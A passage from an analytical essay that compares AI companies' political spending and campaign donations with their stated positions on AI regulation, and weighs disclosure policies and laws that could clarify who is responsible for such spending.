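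OpenAI's actions conflicted with its statements from August 2024 to April 2026 and have mostly matched them since. Outsiders can't know whether it changed its mind or gave in to angry staff and bad publicity. But a legislator who relied on its general support for regulation in 2025 would have misjudged the company.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

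*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman's signature was not a private act, because only OpenAI can carry out what he promised. But he describes his political giving as private, and he and his wife had given $25 million to the president's super PAC. The president may not have separated his role as a donor from his role as OpenAI's representative. However, Brockman may have attended simply because Sam Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

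The accord counts as a promise rather than a political act, because the companies gave up nothing by signing it and face no penalty for breaking it. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start" and that Altman told Vanity Fair it was "much better than nothing" and that more would be needed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

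A company that promised in the accord to use outside evaluators can't easily oppose an audit bill on the grounds that audits are expensive or impractical. Wiener made much the same point about SB 1047 in 2024, when the promises were vaguer. A company could still object to the penalties, or doubt that there are enough competent auditors. The accord also can't be used to condemn anything the signatories did before September 29, including all the primary campaigns.

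### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's promises go further than OpenAI's, so there is more to check against its political behaviour. In its July 2026 announcement, Anthropic said transparency was no longer enough and summarised its Advanced AI Framework, which it called the strongest proposal from any leading lab or policymaker. Under the framework, developers would have to submit dangerous models to independent evaluation. Governments could fine companies for unsafe practices and would ultimately be able to slow or block a model's release.

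Anthropic's positions on bills mostly match its safety commitments. Amodei argued in the New York Times that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt, and he proposed a federal transparency standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It also opposed the Illinois liability shield while OpenAI was still supporting it. Munis reported that Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed the stricter Illinois bill early on, when that bill was called SB 3261.

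SB 1047 fits less well. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to punish unsafe practices before they had caused harm. Legislators made some of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he wasn't certain. His letter was more favourable than the one OpenAI sent the same day, but it did not endorse the bill. The 2026 framework includes the kind of early enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to weaken. Anthropic could say that its models had become far more dangerous in two years. OpenAI could explain its own change in a similar way, and anyone who accepts the explanation from one company should be willing to consider it from the other.

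The match between Anthropic's safety commitments and its political behaviour is also weaker on the RAISE Act. In June 2025 co-founder Jack Clark complained on X that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, although he said Anthropic had no official position. A year later the company said it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states. Support that comes after a bill has passed is only weak evidence of a match, and the same applies to OpenAI's praise for these laws.

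There is no evidence yet that Anthropic is committed to the framework's boldest proposal, the power to block a release. To show that commitment, Anthropic would have to support a bill with that power when the bill had a real chance of passing and the company had a valuable model waiting for release.

### Google and Meta

Google has also asked for regulation in general terms. Pichai wrote in the Financial Times in 2023 that AI was "too important not to regulate". Like OpenAI, Google nevertheless opposed SB 1047. It registered no position on SB 53, while associations it belonged to or had funded opposed the bill or demanded changes. There is much less to judge Google on than OpenAI, partly because it has said less, and a company that says little can look more consistent than its rivals.

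Meta's political behaviour matches its stated policy, and its critics object to the policy itself. The company has complained openly about state rules, opposed SB 1047, and put $65 million into committees that campaign on state races. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to sign. Critics can now also test Meta's behaviour against the accord, since Zuckerberg has promised outside evaluation. If Meta's committees attack a legislator for proposing mandatory audits in 2027, the company will have to explain why it opposes a legal requirement for something it accepts in principle.

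### The race in New York's 12th district

The Democratic primary in Manhattan drew more AI money than any other race. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, or 42 percent of their primary spending. That matches the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent against him plus the $13.2 million that Citation Needed counts in his favour. Stan's higher figure for Public First may include later reports.

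Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, after the legislature had passed his RAISE Act but before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. Bloomberg Government reported that Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against him by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race on his side. Common Dreams reported that spending against Bores, who lost in June, had reached $5.7 million by the time Demand Progress, a campaign group, launched a tracker of the network's money.

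On June 3, in the last weeks of the race, OpenAI named the RAISE Act as a model for the country. At the time, a network that OpenAI's president had helped found with $25 million was trying to defeat the legislator who wrote the act. If the network's spending counts as OpenAI's, the company was punishing him for a law it praised.

Under the graded test, the result is milder. The Brockmans' gift is leadership-linked, so it shows a conflict between OpenAI's stated policy and its president's spending, but it only adds weight to a verdict on the company. By proportional look-through, the couple's share of the money spent against Bores was about $2.7 million. Amodei's $1 million gift to the Public First super PAC is company-backed. His share of the money spent for Bores was at most about $570,000, if the network's three committees, which had spent $23.3 million, are treated as one pool. Anthropic's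 restricted gifts and its company PAC do not count here.

The choice of rule matters most for OpenAI:

| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company acts only | Conflict until April 2026, mostly match since; no evidence from the Bores race | Mostly match; no evidence from the Bores race | Conflict in 2024, little evidence since | Matches its open opposition to state rules |
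| Company-backed acts as well | A weak extra conflict over SB 53 | Amodei's gift strengthens the match | A weak conflict over SB 53 | No change |
| Leadership-linked acts as well | Mixed even after April 2026, because of the Bores race | No change | No change | No change |
| Everything that networks and staff do | Conflict, although some staff paid to support Bores | Match | No clear change | No change |

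The verdict on Meta hardly changes with the row of the table used, because the company spent its own money on its own interests. The verdict on Anthropic is also fairly steady, because its leaders, its staff and the company itself all lean the same way on regulation. OpenAI's critics and defenders can agree on every fact about the New York race and still reach opposite verdicts if they use different rows.

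### What spending can't show

Even a correctly attributed gift may be weak evidence of what the donor wants from AI policy, because candidates hold positions on many subjects. When Demand Progress launched its tracker, the three candidates who had benefited most from Leading the Future's spending were all Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. (with $1.4 million), Melissa Bean and Ritchie Torres. A donor might like Torres for his views on AI, for his centrism, or because he looked likely to win. An endorsement from the network also does not mean that a candidate opposes all regulation. In May it endorsed three Democrats who had each said that AI needed regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

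Donors also pay for access. AnthroPAC gave to Jay Obernolte, the co-author of the federal preemption draft. The committee was much more likely seeking access to someone who helps write AI law than signalling Anthropic's support for a broad preemption bill. The same caution should apply to Altman's small gifts to politicians with power over AI.

The advertisements are a poor guide to a donor's position on AI law. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, argues that when an industry is unpopular, its PACs run ads about unrelated subjects such as housing or jobs. Viewers of such ads can't tell which AI law the donor had in mind.

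The choice of target can be more revealing. Leading the Future chose to attack Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, first, and its Democratic arm called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated". That is good evidence of what the network opposed in late 2025. What the network hoped to gain is less clear, since Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety. That result fits Molly White's view that such spending is mainly a message to other candidates.

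### Leading the Future endorses the RAISE Act

In 2026 Leading the Future endorsed the law, but Transformer reported that the group kept backing candidates who opposed strict regulation. If its leaders changed their minds, which is the simplest explanation for the endorsement, one might have expected them to make peace with Bores, or at least explain what had persuaded them.

The law may also have changed more than the group's position did. Hochul had the bill rewritten to be closer to California's SB 53 before she signed it. Someone could reasonably oppose the original bill and accept the final law.

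Tactics would explain the timing better. By then the network couldn't stop the RAISE Act, and endorsing it removed an easy line of attack. The endorsement might also help the campaign for preemption. If Congress has to write a national standard, an industry group could prefer to model it on the RAISE Act, which doesn't mandate audits, rather than on Illinois's SB 315. However, the network's sister nonprofit endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, which doesn't fit this theory very well.

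There was also pressure from OpenAI's staff, and the company had just moved towards the state laws. In October, Altman had conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, according to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

A mix of pressure and tactics seems the most likely explanation for the change, because the group changed its messages more than its spending. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, and how it uses that money will be a better test. The change was probably real if the group supports candidates who want the RAISE Act's duties in federal law, but the endorsement was probably for show if it attacks the next state legislator who proposes something similar.

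### Favouring federal rules over state ones

A company can support federal safety rules and oppose state ones without contradicting itself. Few people, for example, think each state should write its own aircraft standards. OpenAI has argued that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match, and that Congress could base a single national regime on the laws some states already have. Wiener answered in 2024 that California had passed a data privacy law without waiting for Congress. Until Congress acts, a company that opposes a state bill is opposing the only rule available.

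A company that sincerely prefers federal rules should oppose preempting state laws without replacing them. OpenAI failed that test in 2025, when it asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary reviews and reportedly supported the moratorium. Its 2026 agenda does better, at least on paper, because it supports preemption only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place" and only for state laws on the same risks. OpenAI has also backed two bills in Congress that would require outside audits.

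A company worried about a patchwork of state laws has reason to oppose weak laws as well as strict ones, since both can add to it. OpenAI supported SB 3444, an unusually weak Illinois bill, saying it would help to harmonise standards, although the bill differed sharply from California's law. That suggests the company's objections to state laws depended on what they required.

The argument that companies oppose state rules because they prefer national ones is weakest for Meta. Meta endorsed the SANDBOX Act, which would allow exemptions from federal rules, while Google did not endorse it under its own name. Opposing state rules while seeking relief from federal ones looks more like a preference for fewer rules than for national ones.

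The test also applies to Anthropic, which seems willing to accept preemption if the federal safeguards are adequate. Its framework gives a rough idea of what it considers adequate. If Anthropic supported a federal ceiling without independent evaluation and the power to block a release, it would be accepting much less than it has asked for.

Whether a company accepts a federal floor is weaker evidence than how it responds to the loss of specific duties, because a company that sincerely objects to a patchwork of state laws would reject a floor too. A researcher could compare the FRONTIER Act's requirements line by line with those of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, then ask each company which missing duties it tried to restore and which it was content to lose.

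## Company policies and legal reforms that would settle attribution

Companies already have most of the facts that outsiders lacked in 2026. OpenAI can find out when Chris Lehane advised Leading the Future and what he did for it, and Anthropic can read its own gift agreements. Either company could publish these facts without waiting for a new law.

### What companies can do themselves

Each of these steps would help to settle one factor in the graded test:

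| Step | Factor it would settle | Open question from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every political payment, including association dues | Source of funds | Did OpenAI pay Build American AI? |
| Require board approval and record who chose each recipient | Authorisation | Did the same people plan Anthropic's gifts and Dario Amodei's? |
| Publish the terms of restricted gifts | Say over the recipient | What may Public First Action do with Anthropic's $40 million? |
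| State positions on named bills before the vote | Match of purpose | Which parts of Leading the Future's programme does OpenAI want? |
| Keep policy staff out of executives' private giving, and log any exceptions | Company staff or resources | How much did Lehane do? |
| Publish disagreements with trade associations | The company's response | Did Google agree with TechNet about SB 53? |

The table leaves out the donor's rank and past giving because public records usually show both.

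Association dues should be easy to publish, because a company already needs to know how much of them pays for lobbying or elections, which it can't deduct from its taxes. The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) gives two good examples. Visa promises to name the US associations to which it pays at least $25,000 a year, and the Californian utility PG&E reports the non-deductible part of its dues. But a list that left out nonprofits and party groups would have the same gaps as OpenAI's June statement.

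AI companies could copy the New Jersey energy company PSEG's policy on gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. The group has to explain what the money is for, keep it separate or earmark it, and say who makes its decisions. PSEG may also ask for a letter certifying that the group won't use the gift to influence New Jersey elections. Two senior executives, one of them the general counsel, must approve each gift, and a board committee must hear about any gift above $250,000 within one business day. Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action was 80 times that size. If Anthropic had published such a letter in February, reporters would have known about the ban on election use two months before Transformer asked about it. The letter wouldn't have shown whether the gift let the group spend more of other donors' money on elections.

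California law limits how far OpenAI can restrict its employees' own politics, but the company can decide what Lehane does in his job. It could tell him not to help colleagues donate to groups that campaign on AI policy. If he had helped anyway, a log of what he did and when would show whether his help was substantial, which is the main open question about the Brockmans' grade.

### The CPA-Zicklin Index

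The Center for Political Accountability and the Wharton School's Zicklin Center have scored the whole S&P 500 on political disclosure every year since 2015. Their researchers look only at what a company publishes on its own website. They apply 24 indicators worth up to 70 points and convert the total to a percentage. Disclosing payments to trade associations earns up to 6 points, and disclosing gifts to super PACs and similar groups earns up to 4. Partly meeting an indicator earns half its points. A company with a clear policy against a type of spending gets full marks for that type, since it has nothing to disclose.

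In 2025 the average for 494 large companies was 60.4 percent, up from 39.8 percent in 2015. The average for 489 smaller listed companies was only 18 percent. Companies involved in AI ranged from nearly perfect to zero:

| Company | 2025 score | Where it lost most of its marks |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 97.1% | No board committee approves the spending |
| Meta | 97.1% | No board committee approves the spending |
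| Microsoft | 85.7% | Payments on ballot measures |
| Amazon | 82.9% | Only partial disclosure of payments to associations and nonprofits |
| Oracle | 75.7% | Ballot measures, associations and nonprofits |
| Nvidia | 64.3% | Independent expenditures, ballot measures and regular reports |
| Palantir and Tesla | 0% | Everything |

OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the index because neither was a listed company. OpenAI's June statement would probably have earned it few points for banning spending, because the company said what it had not done and left room to change its approach. The index also covers gifts to attorneys general associations. OpenAI gave these groups $275,000 and didn't mention it in the statement.

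The index doesn't cover lobbying or test whether spending fits a company's stated values, so a high score is weak evidence of what the company wants from government. The Center for Political Accountability published a warning about this because companies were citing their scores to argue against shareholder proposals on those subjects. Alphabet got full marks on trade associations for barring them from using its money in elections, but that policy doesn't cover a letter from TechNet about SB 53.

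Executives' personal gifts aren't scored either. One indicator covers whether company policy rules out spending based on "the private political preferences of executives". Such a policy governs only company money, but the dispute about OpenAI is over whether its president's own money served the company.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Disclosure and limits on spending have both become more common. The number of S&P 500 companies that ban at least one type of election spending rose from 125 in 2015 to 268 in 2025. Companies may have cut back because they had to publish what they spent, or companies that never wanted to spend much may have found a ban easy to adopt.

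Shareholder pressure seems to improve disclosure. Since 2004, investors have filed proposals on political disclosure at 243 of the 494 companies. The 156 that reached an agreement scored an average of 79 percent in 2025, against 65.1 percent for those that didn't and 47.1 percent for companies that investors had never approached. The Center says the pattern holds after accounting for company size. But the companies that agreed to disclose were probably more willing to begin with. Dollar Tree rose from 2.9 to 82.9 percent in a year after an investor pressed it, but the software company Workday rose almost as much without that pressure.

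These figures measure what companies publish, not how much they spend. Meta scored 97.1 percent in the autumn it launched its new super PAC. It got full marks on the indicator for independent expenditures because its policy is not to make them, though its super PACs exist to do so. The score wasn't a mistake, because the index counts gifts to super PACs separately, but disclosure clearly didn't stop Meta from spending.

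The evidence on company value is mostly about political activity, not its disclosure. In a 2012 paper, *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value*, John Coates, a Harvard law professor who wrote the index's foreword, compared S&P 500 companies before and after *Citizens United*. Outside heavily regulated industries, politically active companies tended to be worth less relative to their assets, and their shareholders tended to have less power. Companies that were active in 2008 also had lower values than others in 2010, after the ruling had made political spending easier. Coates took this as a sign that political activity was part of the cause. He also found that 11 percent of the people who were chief executives in 2000 and had retired by 2011 went on to political posts, so some may have had personal reasons to spend company money on politics. His results support telling shareholders about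 the spending, but they don't show that disclosure raises a company's value. They also may not apply to AI companies, since new laws could soon make theirs a heavily regulated industry.

### Should shareholders decide?

Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson made the best-known case for shareholder control in *Corporate Political Speech: Who Decides?* (2010). They pointed out that the law treats a political donation like an ordinary business decision, which managers can make without asking or telling shareholders. That rule works for choosing a supplier, because managers and shareholders both want a good price. It works less well for politics, because an executive may have strong personal views and shareholders may mind being associated with a cause even if the donation costs them almost nothing.

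Bebchuk and Jackson proposed that shareholders should have a say in how much a company spends and on what, that independent directors should oversee the spending, and that companies should disclose the amounts and recipients, including money sent through intermediaries. Shareholders could vote to relax or tighten the first two rules. Britain has a similar rule in the Companies Act 2006, under which a company generally needs its shareholders' approval before it gives more than £5,000 in a year to political parties and similar organisations.

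Public Citizen's *Corporations United* offers some support for their worry about executives. It studied the 20 companies that gave most to super PACs between 2010 and 2020, and found that each company's donations matched the politics of the people who ran or owned it. But 16 of the 20 were private companies, many with a dominant owner who had few other shareholders to offend. The four public companies gave about $17 million of the $118 million total. Public companies may be more restrained, or they may prefer trade groups, which spent another $226 million over the decade without naming their donors.

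Critics reply that political gifts are usually too small to matter to investors, who can sell their shares if they object. They also expect activists who own a few shares to use disclosure to pressure companies out of politics. In *The Non-Expert Agency* (2013), Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, and Allen Dickerson argued against using the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to police partisan politics. The argument about size is weaker for AI companies because a single state law can affect which models they may release, even if a gift such as Anthropic's $40 million may be small beside the company's other spending.

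Requiring shareholder approval would settle whether a company had authorised a political gift from its treasury. It would do little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, unless independent directors also had to agree. It would not have affected the Brockmans' personal gifts.

### What going public changes

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. In the filing, it warned investors that officials might single it out because of its views on AI safety, citing the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company has no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes Axios.

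Anthropic told investors that its policy positions were its own and could be costly. This is useful evidence for attribution because investors can sue over misleading statements. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that safety is also part of the company's brand. But the reported warnings concern Anthropic's positions and don't commit it to itemising its political gifts.

SEC regulation doesn't specifically require such a list either. In 2011 Bebchuk, Jackson and eight other law professors asked the SEC to make listed companies disclose their political spending. The petition drew more than a million comments, but the SEC didn't act on it. Since December 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the agency from finalising any such rule, including one on payments to nonprofits or association dues. Companies can still disclose voluntarily, and shareholders can ask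 them to.

Shareholders in listed companies can usually put a proposal to a vote once they have held enough shares for long enough. Proposals on political spending won an average of 42 percent of the vote in 2026, compared with 27.9 percent for shareholder proposals generally, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). These votes are usually advisory, but boards may find it awkward to ignore that much support.

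It has become harder to predict whether a shareholder proposal will reach the ballot. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a proposal out, but the agency has withdrawn from that process. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* reports that six companies excluded political-disclosure proposals on their own authority. An investor sued one of them, and the company settled by agreeing to adopt part of the proposal. Another company announced an exclusion, reversed the decision and then largely did what the investor had asked.

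At Anthropic, the founders may have the final say on political gifts anyway. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, listed founder control first among their points from the filing. If the founders can outvote everyone else, investors can't stop a political gift, though they can embarrass the founders over it.

### What new disclosure laws would have revealed

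The DISCLOSE Act is the main federal proposal for naming hidden donors. The House passed a version in 2010, and another stalled in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote, short of the 60 votes it needed. Under recent versions, a company, union or nonprofit that spends more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in an election cycle would have to name the donors who gave it $10,000 or more. Giving money to a super PAC would generally count as campaign spending.

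In 2026 the Act would have helped most with Public First Action, by requiring it to name the large donors behind its transfers to its super PACs. It would also have made many private companies name their owners, so the public wouldn't have needed reporters to connect Lonsdale Enterprises with Joe Lonsdale.

The Act would probably have missed two of the cases that matter most here. A group doesn't have to name a donor who forbids campaign use in writing if it keeps his money in a separate account. Anthropic's gift would have qualified if Public First Action had set up such an account. The Act also covers only campaign spending, so Build American AI could have kept its funders secret as long as it promoted preemption and the AI industry without backing or attacking candidates, and Leamer's claim about OpenAI would still be unproven.

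Some states trace the money further back. Arizona's voters passed a law in 2022 that makes big campaign spenders trace contributions above $5,000 to the people or businesses that originally earned the money. A nonprofit can't satisfy the law by naming another nonprofit. But the nonprofit must first give its donors 21 days to opt out of having their money spent on campaigns, and those who opt out stay anonymous. A donor who gave on Anthropic's terms would therefore stay anonymous under Arizona's law, as under California's. State laws also don't govern races for Congress, where the AI networks did much of their spending.

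A smaller change to federal lobbying law might reveal more about companies. Congress could extend the LD-203 form, which companies that lobby already file, to cover payments to super PACs, 501(c)(4) groups, trade associations and the party groups that work to elect state officials, whatever the money is for. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report any payment to Build American AI, and Anthropic would have had to report its restricted gifts.

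None of these laws would settle the argument about Greg Brockman, because his gifts were never hidden. The $1 million from Amodei that the Washington Examiner found in federal filings wasn't hidden either. A law could require a company to report staff help for an executive's super PAC, which would address Lehane's role. But no donor report can show whether Brockman gave to help OpenAI or humanity. Fearn argues that this distinction is especially hard to maintain because Brockman is still OpenAI's president.

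### The case for donor privacy

The strongest argument against wider disclosure comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and a state court fined it $100,000 for refusing. Members whose names became public earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state could not have the list, because exposing members could frighten people out of joining.

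The Court relied on that case in 2021, when it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. It has been more willing to uphold disclosure rules in elections. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the rules on naming who pays for campaign advertising. The Court has also long allowed exemptions for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals.

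Disclosure can also lead people to wrongly blame a company for a private gift. In 2008 Brendan Eich gave $1,000 to a campaign to ban same-sex marriage in California, and the public record listed his employer, the software maker Mozilla. When Mozilla made him chief executive in 2014, the donation provoked a boycott, and he resigned within two weeks. The donation was his own, though many people thought his views made him unfit to lead the company. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic might reasonably worry that a gift to Alex Bores could be held against her in the same way.

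Companies may also fear retaliation from the government. The Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure, says the Trump administration has rated companies on their loyalty. Anthropic warned its investors that officials might target it for its views. A smaller company that wanted stricter AI rules might support them only if it could do so anonymously.

These are good reasons to protect small donors and keep exemptions for people in real danger, but weaker reasons to hide a company's treasury gifts, since legislators need to know when a company is paying for a campaign about its own regulation. Congress could raise the $200 threshold for naming individual donors to, say, $1,000 with almost no effect on attribution, because the gifts in dispute run to millions of dollars.
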